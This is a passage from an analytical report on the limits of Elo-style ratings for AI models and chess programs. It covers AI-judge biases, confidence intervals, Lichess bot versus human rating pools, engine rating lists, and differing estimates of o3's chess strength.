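Question difficulty cancels out of the rating gap between two models. Suppose models A and B score 75% and 50% on hard questions, and 90% and 75% on easy ones. The accuracy gap is 25 points on the hard questions and 15 on the easy ones. But in both sets, A alone is right three times as often as B alone, so the rating gap is 191 points in both.

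Questions that every model gets right or every model gets wrong don't affect the ratings. In DiagnosticIQ, all 29 models answered 178 questions correctly and none answered another 144 correctly, so these 322 questions produced only ties. Adding a thousand trivial questions would raise every model's accuracy without changing the ratings.

But the result assumes that a single number describes each model's ability. Suppose A is better on air handling units, the machines that circulate air in a building, and B is better by the same margin on everything else. Each model is the only one right on 20% of questions in its stronger subject and 5% in its weaker subject. With equal numbers of questions on the two subjects, their ratings are equal. In DiagnosticIQ, 58% of the questions concern air handling units, and with that mix A would lead by about 33 points. The ratings would therefore depend on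 the mix of subjects, even if every question were equally difficult. The fit also doesn't estimate how hard any question is, whereas Epoch AI's capabilities index estimates a difficulty for each benchmark.

The answers are not independent either. De Silva and colleagues generated the 5,180 questions from 118 rules written by engineers, about 44 per rule. A model that gets one of a rule's questions right tends to get the others right too. De Silva and colleagues estimate that the whole set carries about as much information as 130 independent questions.

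This makes the published intervals too narrow, because the bootstrap resamples questions instead of rules. The interval is 1711 to 1742 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1684 to 1714 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. De Silva and colleagues call these non-overlapping, but they share three points. For accuracy, intervals based on rules were 3.2 times as wide as those based on questions. Widening the Elo intervals by the same factor would put Opus at 1727 give or take about 50. In a test that compared the top two models rule by rule, equally good models would show a difference as large as the one observed about half the time. De Silva and colleagues accept that the Elo gap, though based on 633,252 results, does not separate the leaders.

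People could get this kind of rating by taking the test. Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of the questions and averaged 45%, but De Silva and colleagues did not include them in the fit. Forty questions would also have been too few for a precise rating.

### Biases of AI judges

Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, but an AI judge can still choose between two answers and costs much less than human voters. Rankings such as GDPval-AA, which covers professional work, use an AI judge.

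Changing the AI judge can shift a model's score by more than the published margin of error. In an example from Kargi and Salinas on Arena-Hard, the benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 beat the reference model 79% of the time with one judge and 49% with another, and it fell from second place to eighth. The published margins of error were 2 and 2.5 percentage points.

To study such errors, Kargi and Salinas had eight openly available models each judge about 25,000 Chatbot Arena battles that already had human votes. The battles involved 55 models. The judges scored every answer from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity, and the answer with the higher average won.

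*Position bias* is a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Three judges with complete data chose the answer shown first 61% to 66% of the time, and when the order was reversed, 30% to 36% of their decisive verdicts flipped. Researchers usually correct for this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the marks, as Kargi and Salinas did for their ratings. Using a single order changed the average error in the ratings by only about 3 points, but the ratings of some of the strongest models changed by more than 100.

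All eight judges also had a *length bias*. When they gave two answers nearly equal marks, they preferred the longer one between 55% and 81% of the time. Human voters may also like long answers, so this bias doesn't necessarily make AI-judged ratings differ from human-voted ones. After adjusting for model strength, Kargi and Salinas found little or no link between a model's typical answer length and the error in its rating for five of the eight judges.

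*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. Compared with the other judges, a judge's marks for models from its own family were between 0.07 points lower and 0.29 points higher than its marks for other models. These differences are small on a ten-point scale, but they recur across battles. Models from the judge's own family rose in the ratings under all eight judges on the main set of battles, and under five of seven on a newer set. A judge from an unrelated family, or a panel of several judges, is a better safeguard than reversing the order of the answers, which does not reduce self-preference.

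### The right order on a stretched scale

The AI judges and human voters agreed on fewer than half of the battles when ties counted as a third possible verdict. When both picked a winner, they agreed 72% to 78% of the time. Random disagreements largely average out over thousands of battles, and the judges' rankings of the 55 models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the ranking from human votes.

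The distances between models were less accurate. Kargi and Salinas left out one model at a time, estimated its rating from AI-judged battles, and compared the estimate with the model's rating from human votes. The average error was 45.9 points. On average, the estimates were 61 points too low for the weakest quarter of the models and 40 points too high for the strongest quarter, so they overstated the gap between the two groups by about 100 points.

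For example, suppose A's answers are always slightly better than B's, and 64% of people prefer A's answer to any given prompt. Human votes would put A 100 points ahead. An AI judge that detects the advantage every time would pick A in every battle, and the rating gap would have no upper limit. As with test answers, the gap measures how consistently A wins, not how much better its answers are.

Kargi and Salinas corrected for this by replacing each win or loss with a probability:

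$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta s}}$$

Here $s$ is A's average mark minus B's, and $\beta$ is fitted to human votes on battles between other models. Its value ranged from 0.36 to 0.60, depending on the judge. With $\beta = 0.5$, marks of 9 for A and 8 for B give a 62% chance that people would prefer A, and marks of 8 and 2 give a 95% chance. The correction cut the average error to 17.9 points and hardly changed the order of the models.

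They attribute the stretching to the fact that a plain win or loss doesn't show how close a battle was. One of their checks casts doubt on this. When they ignored the size of the difference in marks and counted every win as a 75% chance, the average error was 17.5 points, against 17.8 for their method in the same check. They chose 75% with hindsight, which gave this version an unfair advantage. Still, most of the improvement seems to come from making the results less extreme, whether or not the judge's marks are informative.

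#### Intervals for a new model

*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to set an interval for a new model's rating. Kargi and Salinas took models rated by both an AI judge and human voters, and measured the gap between the two ratings relative to each model's bootstrap error. They then found the multiple of the bootstrap error that would have covered the gap for about 90% of these models, and used the same multiple for new ones. Unlike an ordinary bootstrap interval, the resulting interval allows for typical disagreement between the judge and the voters.

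The corrected ratings had a median interval 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge. The top ten models on Arena's November 2026 leaderboard were within 26 points of each other, so even the best of these judges could place a new model near the top but not determine its exact rank.

The 90% also depends on new models resembling the old ones. When Kargi and Salinas applied the old multiple to a newer set of Arena battles, the intervals covered only 71% of the models. Recalculating it raised coverage to 94% but required human-voted ratings for some of the newer models.

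### Judge consistency and the limits of a high correlation

Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, estimated a model's rating without looking at its answers. They had 24 models act as judges of 2,800 pairs of answers, which came from 140 pairings of other models. If $p$ is the share of contests in a pairing that a judge awards to one of the two models, then

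$$\text{Consistency} = 1 - 4 \times \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

A judge scores 1 if it always picks the same model within each pairing and 0 if it splits every pairing evenly. The score had a correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Chatbot Arena ratings, which come from human votes.

A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would score highly whenever one model usually wrote more, although one that always chose the first answer would score 0, because each model came first equally often. The score is therefore a rough indicator for models that nobody has tuned to do well on it.

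The correlation was also much lower among models of similar strength. Ramaswamy and colleagues saw three clusters in their plot, and the correlations within them were 0.74, 0.76 and, for the strongest models, 0.12.

The overall correlation can still be high because it depends on how widely the ratings are spread. The 24 ratings ran from 1008 to 1315. If they were evenly spread, their standard deviation would be about 89 points, and a correlation of 0.91 would leave prediction errors with a standard deviation of about 37. Errors of that size would almost never reverse the order of two models 200 points apart, but would reverse two models 20 points apart more than a third of the time. Among models within 35 points of one another, the same errors would give a correlation of only about 0.24. The 0.12 comes from a handful of models and could be partly chance, but a low correlation should be expected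 among models rated so closely.

Adding a few very weak models to a comparison would raise the correlation without making the method any better at ranking the leading models. The typical error, which was 35 points for Ramaswamy and colleagues' predictions, is therefore more useful than the 91% correlation to a buyer choosing between two leading models.

### Ratings from separate AI judges

Raychev and colleagues warn against subtracting one AI judge's ratings from another's, and the warning applies to their own results. They trained a model to write stories by rewarding whatever one AI judge preferred, and had both that judge and a separate reference judge rate successive versions. Between training steps 320 and 460, the first judge's rating of the model rose from 1808 to 1972, while the reference judge's rating fell from 803 to 502.

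The ratings of 1972 and 502 can't be compared with each other because they come from separate fits, but the changes within each fit can be interpreted. The model's rating rose under the judge used to train it and fell under the reference judge. The reference judge is also fallible. Raychev and colleagues trained it on Reddit votes for human-written stories, and it agreed with 79% of the votes in a held-out set.

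Raychev and colleagues also checked some of the reference judge's ratings against a third AI judge. In two settings, the reference judge had rated stories from one training method 135 and 269 points above stories from another, which predicts that they would win 69% and 82% of direct comparisons. The third judge preferred them in 17 of 40 comparisons (43%) and 25 of 40 (63%). Both predictions are above the 95% intervals for these results, which end at 58% and 76%. Some of the shortfall may be luck, because the researchers had picked each method's highest-rated version.

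In the first of those settings, the reference judge rated one method higher, but 94% of that method's stories began with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition.

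## One chess program rated 2299 against bots and 2895 against people

The rules of chess determine who wins, so a chess rating is free of the biases of voters and AI judges, but it can still vary by hundreds of points depending on the opponents. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a chess program and had it play blitz (games of a few minutes each) on Lichess. It was rated 2299 against bots (other programs) and 2895 against people.

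The program is a transformer with 270 million parameters, the same type of neural network as a language model, but it only evaluates chess moves. Ruoss and colleagues took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The network learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. In a game, it plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. Unlike most strong chess programs, it does not search through the possible replies.

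The two ratings are 596 points apart. If both were on the same Elo scale, that gap would give the network an expected score of about 97% against itself.

Luck can't explain the 596-point gap. The network played 228 games for the lower rating and 174 for the higher one. Against well-matched opponents, that many games would leave each rating uncertain by roughly 50 points either way. The uncertainty is larger if the people were much weaker than the network. In one published game, the human opponent was rated 2145. If that was typical, the 2895 rating could be off by about 225 points, still far less than the gap.

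Ruoss and colleagues describe 2895 as grandmaster level, but that is a Lichess rating, and the grandmaster title depends on FIDE ratings. Lichess ratings tend to be higher than Chess.com ratings, which tend to be higher than FIDE ratings. The network's equivalent FIDE rating could therefore be several hundred points below 2895.

### Three possible reasons for the gap

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations. One is that people usually resign hopeless positions, while bots play on and make the network finish the game. The network is surprisingly bad at this because it has no memory of its earlier moves and, in a winning position, rates many moves as equally good. It can therefore switch between plans and end up with a draw or even a loss.

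This is unlikely to be the main cause. Ruoss and colleagues had already added a partial fix. When the network's top five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%, the program played whichever of them Stockfish rated highest. And if the network were rated 2895 on the bots' scale, it would score 97% against bots rated 2299. To score only 50%, it would have to lose from winning positions in nearly half of all its games, or draw from them in about 94%.

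A second possibility is that people and bots form two pools of players that rarely meet, so the same rating means different things in each. When the network accepted all opponents, less than 4.5% of its games were against people. To get the higher rating, Ruoss and colleagues had to make it turn down games with bots.

They also suggest that the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots punish more severely than people do. Strong players who reviewed its games found that it often sacrifices pieces for an attack. In one game, Stockfish evaluated a sacrifice as unsound, but the opponent failed to find the right defence and blundered six moves later. When the network lost to a bot, the cause was usually a single tactical blunder. This is the most direct evidence for any of the three explanations, though it doesn't show how often people fail to punish similar mistakes.

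Ruoss and colleagues left the question open because it was not central to their work. The games they already had could test two of the explanations. To test resignation, researchers could count a game as won once Stockfish gives the network a 99% chance, then recalculate its rating against bots. If the rating stayed near 2299, resignation would not explain the gap. To test the effect of mistakes, they could find blunders of equal size by the network in both sets of games and compare how often bots and people took advantage.

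Testing whether separate rating pools explain the gap requires another program, such as a conventional engine, to play on Lichess under the same two conditions. If the engine's rating is also about 600 points higher against people, the gap comes from the pools. If it is only 200 points higher, about 400 points of the network's gap come from something particular to the network. The engine would have to be weak enough to lose some games to people, because a perfect score is not enough to determine a rating.

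### Why the two Lichess pools stay apart

Engine developers had complained about bot ratings on Lichess before Ruoss and colleagues published their results. Amanj Sherwany, who developed the engine Zahak, told Kaufman that Lichess bots were "highly underrated" (*Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, 2021). He blamed the many copies of Stockfish that kept beating home-made bots. He added that people mostly played bots in casual games, which don't affect ratings.

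Lichess also uses different starting ratings, 1500 for people and 2000 for bots, according to *Is Lichess Elo system OK?* by Ibai Burgos Sánchez, who maintains a ranking of the site's bots. When players only play each other, their gains and losses roughly cancel out, so their average rating stays close to where it started. Suppose the average bot would earn 2600 against people. If bots play only each other, its rating will stay near 2000, however many games it plays. An occasional rated win against a person brings extra points into the bot pool, but too few to close a 600-point gap.

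A program that often played both bots and people could link the two groups' ratings. In 2021 a bot called MiniHuman had a blitz rating of 2433 and would have been a useful link if it had played other bots regularly, but it had played only one, seven times. One bot leaderboard on Lichess does give bots some reason to play each other, because its rules exclude bots that play only against people.

Even within one pool, the meaning of a rating can change over time. The Maia bots on Lichess are useful for detecting such changes because they run fixed networks that imitate human players. A user in *why is there rating deflation on lichess* noticed that three of them had each lost more than 100 points in three years. People may have improved, or the scale may have shifted. Regular opponents may also have learned the bots' weaknesses, since a fixed network tends to repeat its mistakes.

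### A tournament among programs

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a private tournament of 11 programs, with 400 games for each pairing and 22,000 in total. They fixed the 270-million-parameter network at 2299, its Lichess rating against bots, and calculated the other ratings relative to it. The field included two smaller versions of the network, Stockfish with two time limits, and several versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. (GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general language model, was rated 1755 on Lichess but did not take part in the tournament.)

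| Program | Tournament rating | Lichess rating against bots | Difference | Games on Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 2299 | 0 (fixed) | 228 |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 2156 | +103 | 169 |
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 2054 | −29 | 553 |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 2224 | +68 | 37 |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 2318 | +100 | 46 |
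| Leela with search | 2858 | 2620 | +238 | 44 |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 2713 | −2 | 30 |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 2940 | −5 | 42 |

Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing the tournament ratings directly with those from Lichess. Using the same anchor made the two ratings agree for one program, but Leela with search is still rated 238 points higher in the tournament. Adding a constant to all the ratings from one source would not help, because Stockfish's two ratings, which are now close, would move apart.

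The order of two programs is reversed between the two columns. In the tournament, Leela with search is rated 147 points above the lower-rated version of Stockfish, which gives it an expected score of 70%. On Lichess it is rated 93 points below, for an expected score of 37%. Chance may explain part of this, since 30 or 40 games leave a rating uncertain by more than 100 points either way. Ruoss and colleagues also ran Stockfish on different hardware in the two settings. The opponents were different too, and that alone can change a rating.

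### How the mix of opponents determines a rating

Suppose a player scores 76% against people rated 1500 and 36% against bots rated 1500. The first score implies a rating 200 points above the opponents', or 1700, and the second implies a rating 100 points below, or 1400. The player's overall rating depends on how often it plays each group.

| Share of games against people | Overall score | Rating |
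|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 1700 |
| 50% | 56% | 1542 |
| 4.5% | 38% | 1413 |
| 0% | 36% | 1400 |

The player is equally strong in every row, and each rating correctly summarises the games it was calculated from. But a rating of 1542 predicts a score of 56% against any opponent rated 1500, which is too low for the people and too high for the bots. Playing more games with the same mix of opponents would narrow the confidence interval around 1542 without making the prediction more accurate for either group.

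The player's results alone can't show why the two groups differ. If a bot rated 1500 is stronger than a person rated 1500, other players' results will show the same 300-point difference, and adding 300 points to every bot's rating will correct it. If the player has a weakness that bots exploit, that correction would make predictions for other players worse. The 596-point gap on Lichess could come from either cause or both.

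### When no single ranking fits

In the most extreme case, the results are intransitive and no correction to the ratings can work. If the people in this example also scored 55% against the bots, the player would beat the people, the people would beat the bots, and the bots would beat the player. Any ranking would then get at least one pairing wrong. If each group counts as one player and all three pairings have equally many games, a Bradley–Terry fit puts the player 7 points above the bots. It therefore predicts that the player will score 51% against the bots, when the actual score is 36%.

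Ratings can settle in such a field and still give bad predictions. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that Elo's rule still has exactly one set of balanced ratings when its assumptions fail, and that the ratings will approach it given enough games. The paper also proposes a measure of how intransitive a field is, which uses each player's advantage over each of the others instead of ratings.

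Problems can also arise when the order of the players is clear. Suppose C beats both A and B 55% of the time, and A beats B 65% of the time. C is plainly the best of the three. But if all pairs play equally often, A and C have the same total score (65 + 45 = 55 + 55), so the fit gives them the same rating. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes a similar case, in which a player that usually beats both opponents ties for first place with one of them. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) describes real-world games in its subtitle as "transitive, not additive", meaning that the players have an order but the gaps between them don't add up as the formula requires.

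Adding a second copy of B to this example puts A about 18 points ahead of C, although C still beats A. A gains more than C because it is especially good at beating B. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* warns that people can manipulate Elo ratings by adding near-copies of a player.

The same work cites earlier studies that found intransitive results among Go programs and in chess games between people. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) cites a finding that many games are shaped like a spinning top, with most cycles at middling levels of skill and very few at the highest. To represent cycles, some researchers give each player more than one number, but *On the Limitations of Elo* acknowledges that the results are harder to interpret than a single rating.

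Nobody has shown that the DeepMind network is part of such a cycle. Showing this would require results from games between the people and the bots it played, which rarely take place.

### How computer-chess lists set their level

Rating lists for chess engines have the same problem on a larger scale, because nearly all their games are between engines. SSDF, a Swedish association that tests chess programs, has explained that games among computers alone give only relative ratings. It therefore arranged several hundred serious tournament games between computers and people and used the results to set the level of its list, which made the list human-calibrated in this report's terms.

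Chessprogramming wiki's *SSDF* records six reductions to the list's ratings between 1985 and 1989, the largest of about 70 points. In 2000 SSDF lowered the list by another 100 points because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with people's. The reductions add up to about 280 points, more than the difference between a typical Candidate Master, rated 2200, and a weaker club player, rated 2000.

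Games against people are now a tiny part of the evidence. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) covers 162,991 games by 435 computers, so a few hundred games against people would be less than 1% of the total. The wiki shows no adjustment after 2000. Engines written since then are linked to human players through long chains of games between programs. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* reminds users that the ratings on such lists come from games between computers.

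Another testing group, CCRL, publishes several lists with different rules. Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on the list for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, and 3829 on the list for Chess324, another variant with altered starting positions. The stated error margins are only 9 and 5 points, but they don't cover differences in rules, opponents and rating level between the two lists.

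A program's rating can depend heavily on the starting position. The smallest version of DeepMind's network was rated 2054 in ordinary blitz against bots on Lichess, but only 1539 in Fischer random. Some of that drop may be due to the different players who choose the variant.

Scales can differ in spread as well as level. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates engines in controlled matches and runs some of them on Lichess for comparison. Its strongest version of Stockfish 18 was rated 3582 on the index and 2981 in Lichess blitz. A much weaker version was rated 1427 on the index and 1685 on Lichess. The index's ratings are thus higher for strong programs and lower for weak ones. Its maintainers estimate that

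$$\text{Lichess rating} \approx \frac{\text{index rating}}{1.8225} + 987$$

so a lead of 100 points on the index corresponds to about 55 on Lichess. Those leads predict scores of 64% and 58%, and both can't be right for the same two programs under the same conditions. The maintainers have not adopted the formula, because they see several reasons to distrust it.

### How engine ratings compare with FIDE ratings

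Engine lists also give different ratings at levels where people could check them. The engine developer Larry Kaufman (2020) compared CCRL with CEGT, another engine list, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* Their ratings were roughly the same near 3500, but CCRL's were often 200 to 250 points higher for engines that might match people rated 2100 to 2400 by FIDE. Kaufman attributed this to the different programs that the two groups use to calculate ratings.

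Ed Schröder, who developed the engine Rebel, replied that the ratings on both lists could be far too low. In 2001 his Rebel Century drew a four-game match with the grandmaster Loek van Wely, who was rated 2714. CCRL rated the same program 2543, and CEGT rated it 2379. Two wins and two losses leave a rating uncertain by about 340 points either way, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. CCRL's figure is well within that range, and CEGT's is just inside it.

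A longer record supports Schröder. Another participant listed results from 2002 to 2006 in which versions of the engine Fritz scored 15½ points from 26 games, or 60%, against world-class opponents, including Garry Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik. If the opponents averaged 2750, this would be a performance rating of about 2820. CCRL rated those versions between 2700 and 2830, and CEGT rated them between about 2500 and 2660. The comparison is rough because the matches used different hardware and slower games than the rating lists did.

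A rating against bots can also overstate a program's strength against people. SmallChess, a developer who sold a chess app based on the engine MicroMax, told users that it was stronger than 70% of human players because CCRL rated it at about 1950. Several users complained that they had beaten it easily despite having FIDE ratings far below 1900. People who lost had less reason to write in, so the complaints don't establish how strong the app was, but they do show the risk of using its CCRL rating to compare it with human players.

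Another developer told Kaufman that an engine would earn a proper FIDE rating by playing a series of FIDE-rated tournaments against a variety of people.

### What an engine's 3700 means

Games against people can hardly measure the strength of the engines at the top of these lists. The best human players are rated around 2800. If engine and human ratings were on the same scale, an engine rated 3700 would have a 900-point lead and an expected score of 99.4% against a player rated 2800, who would get about one draw in 90 games. Against an engine rated 3600, the same player would get about one draw in 50. Telling the two engines apart this way would take many hundreds of games.

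Engine lists reach 3700 through a chain of comparisons. An engine rated 2900 scores 64% against one rated 2800, an engine rated 3000 scores the same against the one rated 2900, and so on up to 3700. The Elo formula multiplies the odds across these nine steps, which gives the 3700 engine odds of nearly 180 to one against the 2800 engine. Games among engines can test each step, but not whether the combined advantage would be the same against people.

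The result depends heavily on the assumption that 100 points among engines are worth 100 against people. If they were worth only 55, which is the ratio between the Computer Chess Index and Lichess, nine 100-point steps would add 495 points instead of 900, and the top engine's rating against people would be about 3300. A player rated 2800 would then get one draw in about 9 games instead of one in about 90. The 55-point figure is only an illustration, since bots on Lichess also play mostly other bots, but the 100-point figure is equally untested at this level.

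Kenneth Regan has tried to rate players from the quality of their moves, using the games of people with known ratings to set the scale. In his University at Buffalo notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he concludes that the method works up to about 3100. Above that, the engine he uses to judge the moves is not strong enough, and any estimate needs support from other evidence.

Regan also estimates that perfect chess play would be rated somewhere between 3500 and 4000. He thinks it plausible that Stockfish 17, with enough time and a little randomness, could score at least 25% against any opponent, even a perfect one. By the Elo formula, no player could then be rated more than about 200 points above it. Sixteen engines are rated above 4000 on CCRL's Fischer random list, but that list is for a different form of chess and its level is set separately, so those ratings don't contradict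 his estimate.

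## Three estimates of o3's chess strength on human scales

Many newer language models play better chess than o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, but o3 is still a useful case because three projects estimated its strength on scales meant to match people's ratings and got very different numbers. The estimates were 1686 from Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, 1334 from a leaderboard tied to Lichess ratings, and 758 from a benchmark called LLM Chess. If all three numbers were on one Elo scale, a player rated 1686 would be expected to score 99.5% of the points against a player rated 758.

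All three projects estimated o3's rating from its results against chess engines, which they used as anchors, rather than from games against people.

Kaggle's figure appears in Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, a report on the August 2025 tournament that opened Kaggle's Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested o3 at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much reasoning the model does before it answers. The Lichess-based leaderboard is chessbenchllm, a website where language models play both chess engines and each other.

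| | Kaggle Game Arena | LLM Chess | chessbenchllm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for o3 | 1686 | 758 | 1334 |
| Engine anchors | Stockfish at reduced levels | Komodo Dragon, levels 1–5 and 10 | Maia, Eubos and a random mover |
| Source of the scale | CCRL's engine list | Chess.com | Lichess Classical |
| Information given | Position and earlier moves | Position on request, no earlier moves | Position, earlier moves and the model's previous reasoning |
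| List of legal moves | No | On request | No |
| Illegal moves | Loss after four failed attempts | Loss after three failed attempts | Loss after two failed attempts |
| Time limit | 60 minutes per move | 10 minutes per reply | Only the provider's own limits |
| Effort setting | Provider's defaults | Low | No label |
| Games by o3 | 40 against each other model; number against Stockfish not stated | 197 | 27 |

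(The 60-minute limit is from SiliconANGLE (2025), which reported the rules of the opening tournament.)

### Kaggle's two chess ratings

Kaggle gives each model a field-relative rating, based on games against other models, and an estimated rating on a human scale. For the field-relative rating, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had 11 models play 40 games per pair, with colours split evenly, although Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* had promised more than a hundred. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with the weakest player, DeepSeek V3.2, set at 0, which put o3 at 1009 (interval 928 to 1107). That rating predicts that o3 would score 99.7% against DeepSeek V3.2.

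The human-scale estimate comes from separate games against Stockfish, which can be set to play at weaker levels. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues match a model against several of these levels and estimate its rating by interpolating between the levels' CCRL ratings. They call the result approximate and warn that it is less reliable outside the range of the engines used.

That range seems narrow. tontuftechies' *Meet Kaggle's Game Arena* (2025), a blog post summarising the launch, gives the levels as 0 to 3. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a paper on chess-playing networks, puts level 0 at about 1300 and level 7 at about 2500. If the levels are evenly spaced, level 3 is at about 1800. The estimate of 1686 for o3 would then be inside the range, but most of the other models at the launch would be well below it. Claude Opus 4, for example, was estimated at 667, more than 600 points below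 the weakest engine.

Two accounts of Kaggle's early estimates give very different ratings for o3. The tontuftechies account lists o3 at 2500 and xAI's Grok 4 at 1397, while Chessdom lists them at 1686 and 1395. If both copied Kaggle's numbers correctly, o3's estimate changed by 814 points and Grok 4's by 2. This could happen if o3 won nearly all its games against the four levels in an early run, because those results would have put almost no upper limit on its rating.

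The games between models support the lower figure. In Kaggle's model-against-model ratings, o3 leads Grok 4 by 236 points, which gives it an expected score of 80%. That is close to the 84% predicted by the human-scale estimates of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4. If o3 were rated 2500 and Grok 4 stayed at 1395, the prediction would be 99.8%.

A more basic problem is that Kaggle's estimate uses no games against people. It links o3 to Stockfish, and Stockfish to CCRL's engine list, so the 1686 is comparable with human ratings only if the overall level of CCRL's ratings is calibrated to them. The number of games o3 played against Stockfish is also unclear, and so is the size of the sampling error.

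### How LLM Chess arrives at 758

The anchors in LLM Chess have a more direct link to people. Komodo Dragon, a chess engine, has 25 levels of skill, and its developers estimated each level's rating from games on Chess.com. Level 1 is at about 250 and each further level adds 125, so level $s$ has the rating

$$R_s = 250 + 125(s-1)$$

Level 5 is therefore at 750 and level 10 at 1375.

Kolasani and colleagues kept these ratings fixed and looked for the rating $\hat R$ that made o3's results most probable. This is the Bradley–Terry condition from the start of the report, with only one unknown:

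$$\sum_i \left(S_i - E_i(\hat R)\right) = 0$$

Here $S_i$ is o3's result in game $i$ and $E_i(\hat R)$ is its expected score against the engine in that game. In 197 games o3 scored about 122.5 points. A player rated 723 would be expected to score the same total against these opponents. Because o3 always played black, Kolasani and colleagues added 35 points to offset White's advantage of moving first, which gives 758. (They equate 35 points with a 54% score for White. The Elo formula makes that 28 points, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

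The average Chess.com player has a rating of 611, so 758 would make o3 slightly better than average there.

#### The standard error

The same fit gives a standard error:

$$SE = \frac{400}{\ln 10} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i E_i(1-E_i)}}$$

Each game adds $E_i(1-E_i)$ to the sum. A game between equals adds 0.25, the maximum, while a game that one side is expected to win 99% of the time adds only about 0.01. Lopsided games therefore provide little information about a rating.

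For 30 even games, the sum is 30 × 0.25 = 7.5. Since 400/ln 10 is 173.7, the standard error is 173.7/√7.5, or 63.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 124 points, in each direction. Halving an interval takes four times as many games, and narrowing this one to 50 points in each direction takes about 185 even games.

For o3's 197 games, the sum is about 27.3, equivalent to 109 even games. The standard error is 33 points and the interval is 693 to 823. Games with o3 cost about $8 each in this set-up, so all 197 cost around $1,600.

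#### Results that don't fit one rating

The interval assumes that the engine levels really are 125 points apart for o3. Its results at each level suggest otherwise.

| Dragon level | Fixed rating | o3's score | Score predicted by the fit | o3's rating from this level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 82% | 94% | 546 |
| 2 | 375 | 73% | 88% | 580 |
| 3 | 500 | 76% | 78% | 733 |
| 4 | 625 | 68% | 64% | 792 |
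| 5 | 750 | 72% | 46% | 948 |
| 10 | 1375 | 3% | 2% | 808 |

The last column shows the rating the formula gives for each level separately, including the 35 points for playing black. If Kolasani and colleagues had used only level 1, o3's rating would be 546, and with only level 5 it would be 948. Each rating is uncertain by roughly 150 points either way, but chance alone would rarely produce a 402-point difference.

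Timeouts may be part of the explanation. In games against the engine, OpenAI's reasoning models sometimes failed to reply within 10 minutes, and Kolasani and colleagues counted those games as losses. O3 loses a full point for a timeout even against an opponent it would nearly always beat, so timeouts lower its scores most at the easy levels. If 15% of o3's games at every level had ended this way, excluding them would raise its rating from 758 to about 920.

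Timeouts can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 3 Mini shows a similar pattern and Kolasani and colleagues report frequent timeouts only for OpenAI's models. At high effort, Grok 3 Mini scored 52% against level 1 and 25% against level 5. That drop corresponds to a difference of about 200 rating points, but the two levels are supposedly 500 points apart. Dragon's lowest levels are probably closer in strength when they play language models than when they play people. If so, a model's rating depends on which levels it faced.

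Draws may also matter. A game that reaches 100 moves is declared a draw, and a model that is not given the earlier moves can repeat a position without detecting it. Even against an opponent that moved at random, o3 at low effort drew 3 of 41 games.

### The Lichess anchors and the random mover

chessbenchllm calculates ratings with Glicko-2, the system Lichess uses. Glicko-2 is related to Elo but also tracks a *rating deviation* for each player, which is roughly the standard error of the rating. Every language model's rating moves in response to its results against the anchors and against other models.

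Most of the anchors' ratings come from games on Lichess. chessbenchllm fixes Maia-1100 at 1628, Maia-1900 at 1816 and Eubos at 2357. The numbers in the Maia networks' names are the ratings of the human players they imitate. Eubos is a conventional engine that searches through possible moves, so its strength depends on its thinking time. The site gives it 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move to match Lichess's Classical games.

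These anchors calibrate the upper part of the scale to human ratings to the extent that their Lichess ratings came from games against people. The site's author acknowledges that an anchor's current Lichess rating may drift slightly from its frozen one, but the falling ratings of the Maia bots on Lichess suggest that the drift can be larger.

The lowest anchor is a program that picks legal moves at random. The author set its rating at 400 because Lichess allows nothing lower, so that number reflects a Lichess rule rather than how well the program plays.

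LLM Chess also used a random mover and measured its rating at −122, after 1,000 games against each of Dragon's first four levels. That is 522 points below the 400 that chessbenchllm assigned to its random mover. The projects' ratings for o3 differ by a similar amount, 576 points. Subtracting 522 from chessbenchllm's ratings would not be a valid way to link the two scales, because the 400 was chosen rather than measured, even though it would bring the o3 ratings within 54 points of each other.

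The choice can also distort the ratings above it. A single anchor sets only the level of a scale, but adding a second also sets the distance between the two. On chessbenchllm, the distance from the random mover to Maia-1100 is fixed at 1,228 points. If the games played by the weaker language models imply a distance of 1,700, no set of ratings can match both the games and the anchors, so the fit has to compress the ratings of the models in between.

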